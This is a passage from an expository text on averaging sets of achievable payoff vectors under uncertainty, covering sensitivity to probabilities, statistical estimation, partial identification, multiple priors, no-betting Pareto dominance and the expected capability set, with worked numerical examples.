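As p falls to zero, the average set shrinks smoothly to state 2's achievable set. With lotteries, its distance from that set is 4.47p. But the list of efficient plans changes abruptly at p = 0. The plan "b in state 1, a in state 2" is inefficient for every positive p but efficient at p = 0. The choice in state 1 then has no effect on the expected vector, so the plan gives (4, 3), the same as taking a in both states.

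When some states have probability zero, a plan is efficient if it passes the common-weights test in the remaining states. Plans that were efficient when those states had positive probability remain efficient, and others become efficient. Similarly, with a continuum of states, an efficient plan could take a dominated option in any single state.

This loses nothing in expectation. When p is small but positive, the inefficient plan in the example loses 2p on each criterion, or 0.02 points at p = 0.01. But if the supposedly impossible state occurs, the chooser may have a plan that makes no sense there. A simple precaution is to give every conceivable state a small positive probability when selecting the plan. With lotteries, the size of that probability does not matter, because the same plans are efficient for all positive values.

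Dropping an unlikely state is safe only if its payoffs are moderate. A state with probability 0.001 that offers a payoff of 10,000 on one criterion still adds 10 to the expected score on that criterion.

### Does a better state always help?

Suppose the achievable set in state t is at least as good as the one in state s, meaning that every vector in F(s) lies in the dominated region of F(t). With a single criterion, moving probability from s to t never makes the average set worse. This does not always hold when there are several criteria, as a counterexample by Fayard and colleagues shows.

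State 1 offers only (0, 1), and state 2 offers (0, 1) and (1, 0). State 2 is at least as good because it offers everything state 1 does. When the states are equally likely, the average set is {(0, 1), (0.5, 0.5)}. If the probability of state 2 rises to 3/4, the average becomes {(0, 1), (0.75, 0.25)}. No vector in the new set is at least as high as (0.5, 0.5) on both criteria. Someone who needs an expected score of at least 0.4 on each criterion could get it before the change but not after.

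This happens because the chooser was using the states as a coin flip. Taking (0, 1) in state 1 and (1, 0) in state 2 balanced the two criteria because the states were equally likely. With the new probabilities, the same balance requires a lottery in state 2. If lotteries are available, the chooser can take (0, 1) in that state with probability 1/3 and get (0.5, 0.5) again.

The failure cannot occur if the dominated region of the better set is convex. To prove this, suppose a probability c moves from s to t, and take any plan x. Before the change, these two states contribute

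p(s)x(s) + p(t)x(t) = (p(s) − c)x(s) + (p(t) + c)z,

where z = [c·x(s) + p(t)x(t)] / (p(t) + c).

The vector z is a weighted average of x(s) and x(t). Both lie in the dominated region of F(t), so z does too if that region is convex. F(t) therefore contains a vector at least as high as z on every criterion. Under the new probabilities, the chooser can take that vector in state t and leave the rest of the plan unchanged, which gives an expected vector at least as high as before.

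The proof requires the better set's dominated region to be convex, but neither set has to be convex. For example, {(0, 0), (1, 1)} is not convex, but its dominated region consists of all points with both coordinates at most 1, which is convex. The proof also covers every case with one criterion, because the dominated region is then all numbers up to some maximum.

Moving probability to the better state never lowers the best expected weighted total when the weights are non-negative, even if the set as a whole does not improve. This is because the better state's support value is at least as high as the other state's for all such weights.

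Fayard and colleagues do not consider the failure a defect when the average set combines the choices of many citizens. They expect the average to move closer to the better set without necessarily dominating the old average. For uncertainty about a single citizen, they also propose a different average that always passes this test. In a large population, however, the counterexample depends on everyone with the same menu making the same choice. If three quarters of citizens can choose between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a third of those choose (0, 1), the average is still (0.5, 0.5).

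In the running example neither state is better, so changing p helps some people and hurts others. For weight ratios between 1/3 and 3, raising p by 0.1 changes the best total by 0.5(w₂ − w₁). People who give the second criterion more weight gain, and those who give the first more weight lose.

### A routine for sensitivity analysis

Linearity makes it cheap to check how much a conclusion depends on the probabilities, because the achievable sets need to be analyzed only once.

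1. List the weights to check. If the question is whether one act's average set dominates another's, and both sets are polygons, use (1, 0), (0, 1) and the weights perpendicular to the frontier edges of either act in any state.
2. Compute each act's best weighted total in every state for each of these weights.
3. Subtract one act's totals from the other's, and multiply the differences by the state probabilities. The sum is linear in the probabilities, so setting it to zero gives the break-even point.
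4. See whether the plausible probabilities all fall on the same side of every break-even point.

The list of weights in step 1 does not depend on the probabilities, because changing them alters the lengths of the average set's edges but not their directions. As an example, take the comparison between the running act with lotteries and an act that gives (4, 4) for certain:

| Weights | Running act's best total | Certain act's total | Running act at least as good if |
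|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 7 − 4p | 4 | p ≤ 0.75 |
| (3, 1) | 23 − 10p | 16 | p ≤ 0.7 |
| (1, 3) | 13 + 10p | 16 | p ≥ 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | 3 + 4p | 4 | p ≥ 0.25 |

The running act dominates the certain act when p is between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, the two are unranked. The certain act never dominates, because the running act always has the higher equal-weight total. The same calculation shows that the running act dominates an act that gives (6, 2) for certain if p is at most 0.25. Those two acts were unranked at p = 0.5.

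If the weights are known, one break-even value of p is enough to compare two acts. With weights (2, 1), the running act's best total is 16 − 5p and the certain (6, 2) scores 14, so the running act is better when p is below 0.4. An analyst who thinks p is about 0.39 should collect more data before relying on this comparison, while one who thinks it is about 0.1 probably doesn't need to.

Step 2 also shows which probabilities are worth estimating carefully. If two states give nearly the same difference between the acts, moving probability from one to the other barely affects the comparison, even if the split between them is very uncertain.

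### Probabilities estimated from data

Suppose we estimate the probabilities from frequencies in n independent observations, such as past years of weather. With two states, the estimate of p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.05 if p is 0.5 and there are 100 observations. The error in the average set is 4.47 times the error in p, so it is below about 0.44 in 95% of samples. Halving this bound takes four times as many observations.

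With k states and n observations, the expected total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is at most ½√((k − 1)/n). For ten states and 100 observations, the bound is 0.15, so for convex sets the expected error in the average set is at most 0.15D.

For fixed weights, the estimated best total is the sample average of the best totals in the n observed states. Its standard deviation is the standard deviation of the best total across states, divided by √n. In the running example with p = 0.5 and n = 100, this is 0.5 for weights (1, 3), where the best totals in the two states are 23 and 13. For equal weights it is zero, because the best total is 9 in either state.

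The central limit theorem for random sets describes the errors in the support function at all weights together. Pichler attributes it to Weil and states it for random sets whose size has a finite second moment. As n grows, these errors multiplied by √n behave like a random function whose values are jointly normal, and the Hausdorff error multiplied by √n behaves like the largest absolute value of that function.

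Pichler considers this unsatisfactory on its own, because a single distance does not show where on the boundary the errors occur. He proves a separate result for corners and other points that are uniquely best for some weights. The estimated point is approximately normally distributed around the true one, and its covariance matrix is that of the plan's payoff vector across states, divided by n. In the example, the corner (4.5, 4.5) comes from a plan that pays (2, 7) or (7, 2), so each of its scores has a standard deviation of 2.5/√100 = 0.25. The errors in the two scores always cancel, so the estimated corner stays on the line where the scores add up to 9.

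These results are approximations for large samples. Dunias (2026), in *Finite-Sample Hausdorff Bounds and Hadamard Sensitivity for Regressions with MNAR Covariates*, derives bounds that hold for any sample size. If no vector is further than L from the origin and there are d criteria, the argument implies that with probability at least 1 − δ the error for convex sets is at most

L [ √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) + (√(2πd) + 2)/√n ].

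Shifting all the scores by a constant doesn't affect the error, so we can measure L from the center of the data. In the running example L is then 3.54, and for 100 observations and δ = 0.05 the bound is about 2.8, more than six times the 0.44 calculated directly. But the bound doesn't require knowing the number of states or how the sets vary, so it is more useful when there are too many states to list.

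Small samples can also miss states. A state with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of never occurring in 100 independent observations. Its estimated probability is then zero, so the plan can specify anything for that state without changing the estimated average.

### Average sets in econometrics

Economists use the same statistics when data are incomplete. If a survey records income only in brackets, each answer gives an interval. A plan picks one income from each interval, and the average set contains every mean income compatible with the answers. Nobody chooses from this set. Collecting more answers locates its ends more precisely but does not shrink it to a point.

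Beresteanu and Molinari (2008), in *Asymptotic Properties for a Class of Partially Identified Models*, developed methods for estimating such sets and testing hypotheses about them. *Random sets from the perspective of metric statistics* (2025) says researchers have since used this approach widely, with the Minkowski average of the observed sets as the estimate. The models are called *partially identified* because even unlimited data of the same kind would only narrow the answer to a set.

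Byambadalai (2022), in *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness*, applies it to choosing who should receive job training. Each person has two outcomes, one with training and one without, but the data show only one of them. If outcomes range from 0 to 1, the missing one could be anywhere in between. Suppose half the people were trained and averaged 0.6, while the rest averaged 0.4. The average benefit of training then lies between

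½(0.6 − 1) + ½(0 − 0.4) = −0.4 and ½(0.6 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.4) = 0.6.

These ends come from the support function at the weights (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each pair has a negative weight because the question is about a difference between two entries. Without further assumptions, the interval always includes zero. Assuming that training never hurts anyone raises the lower end to zero, but we cannot confirm that assumption from the data.

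Fankhauser and Peled (2026), in *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates*, show how much this can affect a published finding. They reanalyze data from Castillo and colleagues (2018) on whether impatient students are less likely to finish high school on time. The students chose between payments at different dates, and their choices only narrow each student's discount rate to an interval. For any proposed effect of impatience, each student's possible rates give a set of possible regression errors, weighted in various ways. The proposed effect is compatible with the data if the average of these sets contains zero, meaning that some choice of rates within the intervals makes the weighted errors average to zero.

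| Treatment of the discount rates | 95% confidence interval for the effect |
|---|---|
| Midpoint of each interval, conventional method | −0.152 to −0.020 |
| Any rate in each interval, Fankhauser and Peled's method | −0.226 to 0.020 |
| Any rate in each interval, earlier method | −0.396 to 0.403 |

The midpoint method estimates an effect of −0.086 and rules out zero, but the finding is inconclusive once the rates can lie anywhere in their intervals. About half of the extra width comes from Fankhauser and Peled's more cautious testing procedure rather than from the unknown rates. They report that their interval is about 27% wider than the one the same procedure gives with midpoints, so that midpoint interval must be about 0.19 wide, compared with 0.13 for the conventional method.

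The earlier method of Aucejo and colleagues (2017) gives an interval more than three times as wide as Fankhauser and Peled's. It checks the regression's conditions one at a time, so it can fill in the same student's discount rate differently for each condition. Fankhauser and Peled require a single plan for filling in the rates to satisfy all the conditions together.

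## When there is no single agreed set of probabilities

Sometimes an analyst knows only that a probability lies within some range. When the entries of a payoff vector belong to different people, they may also disagree about how likely the states are. In both cases, there is no single prior to put into the formula for the average set.

### A range of priors

Suppose lotteries are available in the running example, and the probability p of state 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Statisticians call such a set of candidate priors a *credal set*. Each prior has its own average set, and there are three ways to combine these sets. In the table, dominated vectors count as achievable.

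| Vectors included | Corners of the frontier | Highest equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable under at least one prior (union) | (2.6, 5.8), (3.5, 5.5), (5.5, 3.5), (5.8, 2.6) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| Achievable under every prior, perhaps by different plans (intersection) | (3.4, 4.2), (4, 4), (4.2, 3.4) | (4, 4) |
| Guaranteed by one plan under every prior | (2.6, 4.2), (3.5, 3.5), (4.2, 2.6) | (3.5, 3.5) |

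The union is a poor basis for promising payoffs, because (5.5, 3.5) is achievable only if p is 0.3, and (3.5, 5.5) only if p is 0.7.

The other two sets differ in whether the plan can depend on p. The vector (4, 4) is achievable for every p in the range, but the plan that achieves it changes with p. If p is 0.3, the chooser has to take a in state 1 and take b with probability 2/7 in state 2. If p is 0.7, the chooser has to take b with probability 5/7 in state 1 and always take b in state 2. Someone who follows the first plan when p is 0.7 gets about (2.86, 5.71), well short of 4 on the first criterion. So (4, 4) can be guaranteed for someone who will learn p before settling on a plan, but not for someone who never learns it.

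To find what one plan can guarantee, let q and r again be the probabilities of taking b in state 1 and in state 2. The first criterion does worse in state 1 than in state 2 whatever the plan, so its expected score is lowest at p = 0.7. The second criterion does worse in state 2, so its expected score is lowest at p = 0.3. The two lowest values are

2.6 + 0.7q + 0.9r and 4.2 − 0.9q − 0.7r.

The two values add up to 6.8 − 0.2q + 0.2r, which is at most 7, so they cannot both be above 3.5. Taking a in state 1 and b in state 2 makes both exactly 3.5.

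These two worst cases cannot happen together, since p cannot be both 0.7 and 0.3. The same plan has an expected equal-weight total of 9 under every prior, although its guaranteed scores add up to only 7. Someone who has weights should therefore compute the weighted total first and then find its worst case.

A cautious decision-maker can also prefer a plan that looked wasteful before. If the range is symmetric and wider than 0.25 to 0.75, taking b in state 1 and a in state 2 gives the highest equal guarantee. When p can be anything from 0 to 1, this plan guarantees (3, 3), while taking a in state 1 and b in state 2 guarantees only (2, 2). For each prior that gives both states a positive probability, some other plan does better than this one on both criteria, but no single plan does better under every prior in the range.

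When p is completely unknown, the intersection and the one-plan guarantee are the same set, which consists of the vectors that lie in every state's dominated region. They can differ only when the chooser has partial knowledge of p.

### Sublinear and superlinear expectations

Molchanov and Mühlemann place these sets in a general theory of non-linear expectations. With a single score, the highest expected value over a set of priors is a *sublinear* expectation. Its value for a sum is at most the sum of the separate values, because the same prior must apply to both terms. The lowest expected value is *superlinear*, so its value for a sum is at least the sum of the separate values. For example, the two acts described earlier each score 0 at worst but together score 1. Changing the sign of the scores turns one kind of expectation into the other.

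This shortcut fails for sets. Changing the sign of every vector reflects a set through the origin, but a set that contained another before the reflection still contains it afterwards. Molchanov and Mühlemann therefore define the two kinds separately, for closed convex sets. Both kinds shift when the sets shift by a fixed vector, scale when the sets scale, and never shrink when the sets grow. They differ in two respects:

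- A sublinear expectation E satisfies E(F + G) ⊆ E(F) + E(G). If the achievable set is the same in every state, the result contains that set.
- A superlinear expectation U satisfies U(F + G) ⊇ U(F) + U(G). If the achievable set is the same in every state, that set contains the result.

The union corresponds to a sublinear expectation. For any weights, its support value is the highest that any prior in the credal set gives. Molchanov and Mühlemann take the convex hull of the union, but with finitely many states this adds no vectors if the credal set and the achievable sets are convex, because a mixture of a vector achievable under one prior and a vector achievable under another is then achievable under a mixture of the two priors. If 0.3 and 0.7 were the only candidates for p, the credal set would not be convex, and the hull would add (4.5, 4.5), which is achievable under neither value.

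The intersection is a superlinear expectation. It is the largest convex set whose support value, for any weights, is at most the lowest support value across the priors. Its support value can be lower than that limit. With equal weights, the highest total in the example is 9 under every prior but 8 in the intersection, at (4, 4).

The one-plan guarantee is also superlinear. It consists of all the vectors dominated by some plan's lowest expected scores, taken separately for each criterion. This set always lies inside the intersection, because a vector that one plan guarantees under every prior is achievable under every prior. Molchanov and Mühlemann give a financial example in which the set is strictly smaller than the intersection. A portfolio is equally likely to be empty or to hold one unit of one currency and a debt of one unit of another, and the owner can exchange either currency for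 the other at a rate of two to one. Their risk measure amounts to letting the probability of either state rise to 5/7.

In this application, a position is acceptable if its superlinear expectation contains the zero vector. Suppose someone holds the running act and owes 4 units on each criterion. The position is acceptable under the intersection but not under the one-plan guarantee. Since somebody has to carry out a plan to pay the debt, the one-plan guarantee is the safer test unless p will become known in time.

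### Choosing an act under a range of priors

Once the weights are known, every payoff vector reduces to a single total, and the standard rules for credal sets apply. *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) reviews three of them. To see how they differ, suppose one act yields a total of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, another yields the reverse, and a third yields 4 in either state. Let p again be between 0.3 and 0.7.

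- *Γ-maximin* selects the act with the highest worst-case expected total. That is the third act, which is sure of 4, while each of the others could be worth as little as 3.
- *Maximality* dismisses an act only if some other act is better under every prior. It keeps all three.
- *E-admissibility* keeps an act only if it is best under at least one prior. It dismisses the third act, because one of the other two is worth at least 5 whatever p is.

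So Γ-maximin selects the one act that E-admissibility rules out. The conflict disappears if the chooser can toss a fair coin between the first two acts, since the toss has an expected total of 5 under every prior and beats the third act under all three rules.

### People with different priors

The guarantee calculation used p = 0.7 for the first criterion and p = 0.3 for the second, as if the criteria belonged to two pessimists with different beliefs. If the entries belong to real people who disagree, the same calculation gives each person's expected payoff by that person's own lights. Let D(s) be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the probabilities that each person gives to state s. The average set becomes

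Σ D(s)F(s),

where D(s)F(s) multiplies each person's payoff in state s by that person's probability for s. If everyone has the same prior, every entry of D(s) is p(s), and this is the ordinary average set.

Suppose again that the first score is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's. The table shows the four plans under two pairs of beliefs about state 1.

| Plan | Alice 0.2, Bob 0.8 | Alice 0.8, Bob 0.2 |
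|---|---|---|
| a in both states | (3.6, 6.2) | (2.4, 3.8) |
| a in state 1, b in state 2 | (6, 6) | (3, 3) |
| b in state 1, a in state 2 | (3.8, 3.8) | (3.2, 3.2) |
| b in both states | (6.2, 3.6) | (3.8, 2.4) |

With the first pair of beliefs, each person thinks the state in which the second plan favors them is more likely, so each values that plan at 6. With the beliefs swapped, each thinks the state in which it gives them only 2 is more likely, so its value to each falls to 3 and the third plan dominates it. The probabilities therefore affect which plans are efficient when priors differ, although they had no effect under a common prior as long as they were positive.

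The common-weights test still works after a small change. Let w₁ and w₂ be the welfare weights on Alice and Bob, and p₁(s) and p₂(s) their probabilities for state s. The weighted total of their expected payoffs is

w₁ Σ p₁(s)x₁(s) + w₂ Σ p₂(s)x₂(s) = Σ [w₁p₁(s)x₁(s) + w₂p₂(s)x₂(s)].

Each term on the right involves only one state, so in state s the best plan maximizes the sum of Alice's payoff weighted by w₁p₁(s) and Bob's weighted by w₂p₂(s). If lotteries are allowed, there are finitely many states and options, and all probabilities are positive, then a plan is efficient exactly when, for some positive w₁ and w₂, it maximizes this sum in every state.

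The plan "b in state 1, a in state 2" failed the original test because it needs a weight ratio of at least 3 in state 1 and at most 1/3 in state 2. If Alice gives state 1 probability 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2, equal welfare weights produce ratios of 4 and 1/4, so the plan passes. The plan is efficient whenever Alice's odds on state 1 are at least nine times Bob's.

Disagreement also complicates the theory of coalitions. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, study contracts that specify how a group will divide its earnings in each state. A contract is in the *core* if no subgroup could write its own contract that all its members prefer. If everyone shares one probability distribution, we can test this by checking that each subgroup's expected payoff under the contract is at least what it could expect to earn alone. Grabisch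 and Lorenzini also allow people to have different priors, and beliefs more general than probabilities, but they report no condition that identifies the core in that case.

### An agent with several principals

The people who disagree often appoint someone or build something to act for them. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers a machine that serves two parties with different beliefs and utility functions, such as two nations or a couple sharing a domestic robot. The machine receives observations over time and acts after each one, usually without learning the full state.

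Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal only if it gives each party a weight that changes with the observations. This weight is the party's initial weight times the probability the party's beliefs assigned to the observations so far. The policy must also use each party's own beliefs to predict how well an action will serve that party. When a single observation reveals the state, this is the rule derived above.

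The relative weights can change a lot. If Alice assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of ten observations and Bob assigns 0.5 to each, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. Both can accept this in advance because each expects to be the better predictor.

Critch illustrates the result with a robot that divides a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20, and none at 0. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Alice is 90% sure it will look red, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27. A robot that used fixed weights could not follow this policy, and anything it did would be worse for at least one of them. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) notes that earlier work on multi-objective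 planning had not covered objectives from people with different beliefs.

One can describe such a machine as a device for settling bets. Critch also offers a stranger description, in which the machine acts as if either Alice or Bob has both true beliefs and the correct utility function. Good predictions by Alice then count as evidence for her goals.

The theorem gives a condition for efficiency, which is not enough to determine how control should be shared. A machine that served only Alice, with a weight of zero on Bob, would satisfy it. Critch lists other gaps, including the incentive to misreport beliefs. The result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response. If Bob has seen something Alice has not, she should want to learn from him before betting against him.

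### Spurious unanimity

Alice and Bob may both expect to gain from a plan only because at least one of them is wrong. In the first column of the table, they each expect 6 from a plan that pays a total of 9 in either state, so no shared probability could justify both expectations.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a shared preference gives society no reason to act when people hold it for opposing reasons. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbor. One group expects the bridge to end the country's old way of life and welcomes that change. The other group loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* because the groups share a preference but not the reasons for it.

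Spurious agreement will be common even if everyone is rational and perfectly maximizes expected utility. In Leonard Savage's standard model of such people, it arises whenever two of them have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

A related impossibility theorem further weakens the case for respecting unanimity. Suppose the observer also maximizes expected utility and shares any strict preference that everyone else holds. If individuals differ enough in both beliefs and tastes, the observer must copy either the probabilities or the utilities of one individual. Mongin and Pivato explain that this is why society can accept both the ex ante and the ex post standard when everyone uses the same probabilities, but not when beliefs differ.

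One response is to respect unanimity only where people agree about the relevant probabilities. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) recall an earlier theorem by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which shows that under a condition of this kind society averages people's probabilities as well as their utilities. In the running example, averaging 0.2 and 0.8 with equal weights gives p = 0.5 for both pairs of beliefs. With equal welfare weights, society then always takes a in state 1 and b in state 2, so the disagreement no longer affects the plan.

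But Mongin shows that averaging can go wrong even when everyone agrees on a probability. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white and put it back, seeing only their own draw. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks there is a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, because the other ball would also have to be white. If both people report 10%, any average of their reports is also 10%. But an observer who knows the setup can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. The problem disappears once the two hear each other's reports and revise their own, so an analyst should let people compare their evidence before averaging their beliefs.

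### Telling bets from real gains

Gilboa and colleagues propose a test that respects more agreements. One plan *no-betting-Pareto dominates* another if two conditions hold:

- Everyone the change affects prefers the first plan, judged by their own beliefs.
- There is at least one probability distribution under which all of them would prefer it if they shared that distribution.

People may therefore disagree, as long as the gain does not depend on their disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, the founder of a start-up thinks it has a 90% chance of success but does not want to risk her own money. An investor thinks the chance is 30% and is willing to take the risk for half the profit. The deal meets this condition because they would both still want it if they both believed the chance was 90%.

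The switch that Alice and Bob favor in the second column of the table fails. If they move from "a in state 1, b in state 2" to "b in state 1, a in state 2", Alice gains 1 point in state 1 and loses 3 in state 2, so she benefits only if p is above 3/4. Bob benefits only if p is below 1/4. The switch also lowers their total payoff from 9 to 7 in both states. If they could transfer payoffs, they would do better to keep the original plan and bet on the state. The plan always gives one of them 7 and the other 2, so they could agree that Alice gets the 7 in state 1 and Bob gets it in state 2. Each would value this agreement at 6.

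The test allows some changes that people with different beliefs like. With the first pair of beliefs, Alice and Bob would both give up a guaranteed (4, 4) for the plan that each values at 6. This change passes because both would gain if they agreed that p was 0.5. If they start from a guaranteed (4.5, 4.5), the same change fails, because Alice would gain only if p were below 0.5 and Bob only if it were above.

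Gilboa and colleagues also prove that a shared distribution of this kind exists exactly when, for every list of non-negative weights on the people affected (not all zero), the new plan has a higher weighted total than the old one in at least one state. An analyst can check this without knowing what anyone believes. The switch from a total of 9 to a total of 7 fails this test when the weights are equal.

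Under some views of probability, the test has no purpose. If probabilities were objective and everyone could measure them, disagreements would disappear and nobody would need the test. If they were only a mathematical device for describing a person's choices, a trade based on different beliefs would be no more suspect than one between someone who likes apples and someone who likes bananas. Gilboa and colleagues accept that the second view is coherent, but they point out that people ask experts about probabilities and criticize each other's estimates, and rarely do either with tastes. This distinction seems right for the weather, where one farmer's forecast can be worse than another's.

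It is harder to decide which shared beliefs should count. Gilboa and colleagues describe two partners who could give up a certain payoff of 2 each for a joint investment. In state 1 it pays the first partner 3 and the second nothing, in state 2 these payoffs are reversed, and in state 3 both partners get 4. One partner is sure of state 1 and the other is sure of state 2. The investment passes the test because both would gain if the three states were equally likely. But both partners consider state 3 impossible, and no mixture of their actual beliefs would justify the deal. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, who developed a rival criterion in 2012, consider only such mixtures. Gilboa and colleagues reply that if the partners contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and perhaps both are. This reply supports keeping an open mind about state 3, but it only weakly supports calling the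 investment an improvement.

The objection to bets is also stronger against an outside planner than against the parties themselves. Mongin argues that a planner has no duty to endorse a spurious agreement, which does not mean that Alice and Bob must refrain from making one. Critch argues from the parties' side that if a joint policy leaves out a bet they both want, both would prefer a different policy. An agent who serves only Alice and Bob has little standing to refuse the bet, at least if they have already shared their evidence, but a government that divides land on behalf of thousands of people has more.

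Finally, the test can reject insurance when people do not have a single prior. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the original definition may be too narrow for such people. Suppose Alice and Bob both know only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and each judges a plan by their own lowest expected payoff. Each values "a in state 1, b in state 2" at 3.5, so both would exchange it for a certain (4.5, 4.5). They share the same beliefs and the exchange removes all their risk, but it fails the test. Under any single value of p, their expected payoffs from the original plan add up to 9, so the exchange cannot raise both.

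## Other ways of averaging sets

The average set in the running example contains four vectors, including (4.5, 4.5). For each of them, no achievable vector in either state is at least as high on both criteria.

With one criterion, this cannot happen, because an average of numbers never exceeds the largest of them. Fayard and colleagues reason that if an act yields 8, 3, 4 or 5.5 depending on the state, a policy-maker can rely on at least 3 and should not expect more than 8. They want an average of sets to respect the same kind of limits.

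### The expected capability set

Fayard and colleagues start from two properties of menus:

- *Greater choice.* The union of two achievable sets is at least as good as either of them.
- *Fewer choice.* An achievable set is at least as good as the part of its dominated region that it shares with another set's dominated region.

They conclude that the average should be no better than the union of all the states' sets, and at least as good as what the states' dominated regions have in common. In symbols, if D(s) is the dominated region of the achievable set in state s, and D is the dominated region of the average, then

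∩ D(s) ⊆ D ⊆ ∪ D(s).

Both properties are hard to dispute as claims about menus, but the upper limit also compares an average with a menu in a single state. Someone who thinks of expected payoffs as long-run totals has no reason to accept that limit. An act that offered the union in both states would also have (4.5, 4.5) in its average set, from taking (2, 7) in one state and (7, 2) in the other, so comparing acts by their average sets already respects greater choice.

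To stay within the limits, Fayard and colleagues restrict which vectors can go into an average. Choose a vector b(s) for every state so that

1. b(s) is in D(s), which means that someone in state s could get at least b(s), and
2. for any two states, one of the chosen vectors is at least as high as the other on every criterion.

The *expected capability set* consists of the efficient vectors among all the averages Σ p(s)b(s). The upper limit holds because the chosen vectors can be ranked, and the highest is at least as high as their average. The lower limit holds because a vector in every D(s) can be chosen in every state.

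There is a simple way to find the set by hand. Take a plan and put the states in some order. The first state keeps its vector. In each later state, reduce every score to the lowest score on that criterion so far, including the state's own. Do this for every plan and every order, then delete the dominated averages. In the running example, each plan has two orders:

| Plan | Vectors in states 1 and 2 | Average if state 2 is cut | Average if state 1 is cut |
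|---|---|---|---|
| a in both states | (2, 7), (4, 3) | (2, 5) | (3, 3) |
| a in state 1, b in state 2 | (2, 7), (7, 2) | (2, 4.5) | (4.5, 2) |
| b in state 1, a in state 2 | (3, 4), (4, 3) | (3, 3.5) | (3.5, 3) |
| b in both states | (3, 4), (7, 2) | (3, 3) | (5, 2) |

The expected capability set is {(2, 5), (3, 3.5), (3.5, 3), (5, 2)}. The plan behind (4.5, 4.5) contributes nothing to it, because that plan's two vectors differ so much. Two of the four points come from the plan that looked wasteful before. Lotteries join (2, 5) to (3, 3.5) and (3.5, 3) to (5, 2), but they leave a step between (3, 3.5) and (3.5, 3), so the set is not convex even when the achievable sets are.

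If a plan's vectors are already ranked, nothing needs cutting. In another example by Fayard and colleagues, a plan yields (3, 10) with probability 0.8 and (2, 5) with probability 0.2. Its contribution is (2.8, 9), the same as its ordinary expected vector.

Ten states have 3,628,800 orders, so with many states the calculation needs a computer. Fayard and colleagues write it as an integer programme, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For every ordered pair of states s and t, a variable d(s, t) is either 0 or 1, and the constraint

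b_h(s) ≤ b_h(t) + M·d(s, t)

applies to each criterion h, where M is a very large number. If d(s, t) is 0, b(t) must be at least as high as b(s). If it is 1, the constraint has no effect. At least one of d(s, t) and d(t, s) must be 0, so the two vectors are always ranked. Another 0–1 variable for each listed vector works in the same way to keep b(s) below some achievable vector. The running example has 6 such variables, and ten states with five vectors each have 140. If the achievable sets are polytopes, their inequalities replace the second group of variables. Fayard and colleagues warn that the work tends to grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

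They also prove properties other than the two limits. With one criterion and one outcome per state, the result is the ordinary expected value. Adding a fixed vector to every achievable set adds that vector to the result, and multiplying a criterion by a non-negative number multiplies that criterion in the result by the same number. Improving the achievable set in every state never makes the result worse. The average set is at least as good as the expected capability set, since cutting a plan's vectors can only lower their average.

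Moving probability from a state to a better one never makes the expected capability set worse, but it can make the average set worse when lotteries are unavailable. The published proof has a gap because it swaps the two states' chosen vectors when the worse state has the higher one, which can lower the average if the worse state is much more likely. Giving both states the higher vector fixes this, because the better state's dominated region contains that vector, every other state's vector is still ranked against it, and the average does not fall.

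### Testing the expected capability set

The same argument shows that splitting a state has no effect. If the two halves of a state have different chosen vectors, we can give both halves the higher one. This preserves the ranking, does not lower the average, and makes the halves act as one state. Kadets and Zavarzina's objection therefore does not apply to this average, even for sets that are not convex.

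The 2024 version of the paper by Fayard and colleagues illustrates the advantage with two farmers who run identical market stalls. Each stall sells a basket of 2 apples and 4 carrots and a basket of 4 apples and 2 carrots. A shopper who can afford one basket goes to a stall at random. The average set includes 3 apples and 3 carrots, because the shopper can plan to choose a different basket depending on the stall. The expected capability set contains only the two baskets on sale.

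But the expected capability set can badly understate what a person will get. Someone with equal weights gets a total of 9 in either state of the running example, while the highest total in the expected capability set is 7. The problem remains even when only one act is available. If that act yields (2, 7) in one state and (7, 2) in the other, its expected vector is (4.5, 4.5), but its expected capability set is {(2, 4.5), (4.5, 2)}. The act is certain to yield a total of 9, but both vectors in the set total 6.5.

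This can lead an authority to choose the wrong act. Suppose another act offers the menu {(2, 5), (3.5, 3.5), (5, 2)} in both states. Its expected capability set is that same menu, which dominates the running act's expected capability set. But a citizen with equal weights would get 7 from the menu and 9 from the running act, whichever state occurs. Every other citizen who values outcomes by a weighted total would also expect at least as much from the running act, because the running act's average set dominates the menu.

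By contrast, the expected capability set is accurate for some citizens who need the criteria together. The next table compares three ways of valuing an outcome. The third counts how many bundles of one unit of the first good and two units of the second an outcome contains, which suits someone who needs the goods in that ratio.

| Value of an outcome | Best in state 1 | Best in state 2 | True expected value | Best in average set | Best in expected capability set |
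|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Smaller score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Bundles of 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 2 |

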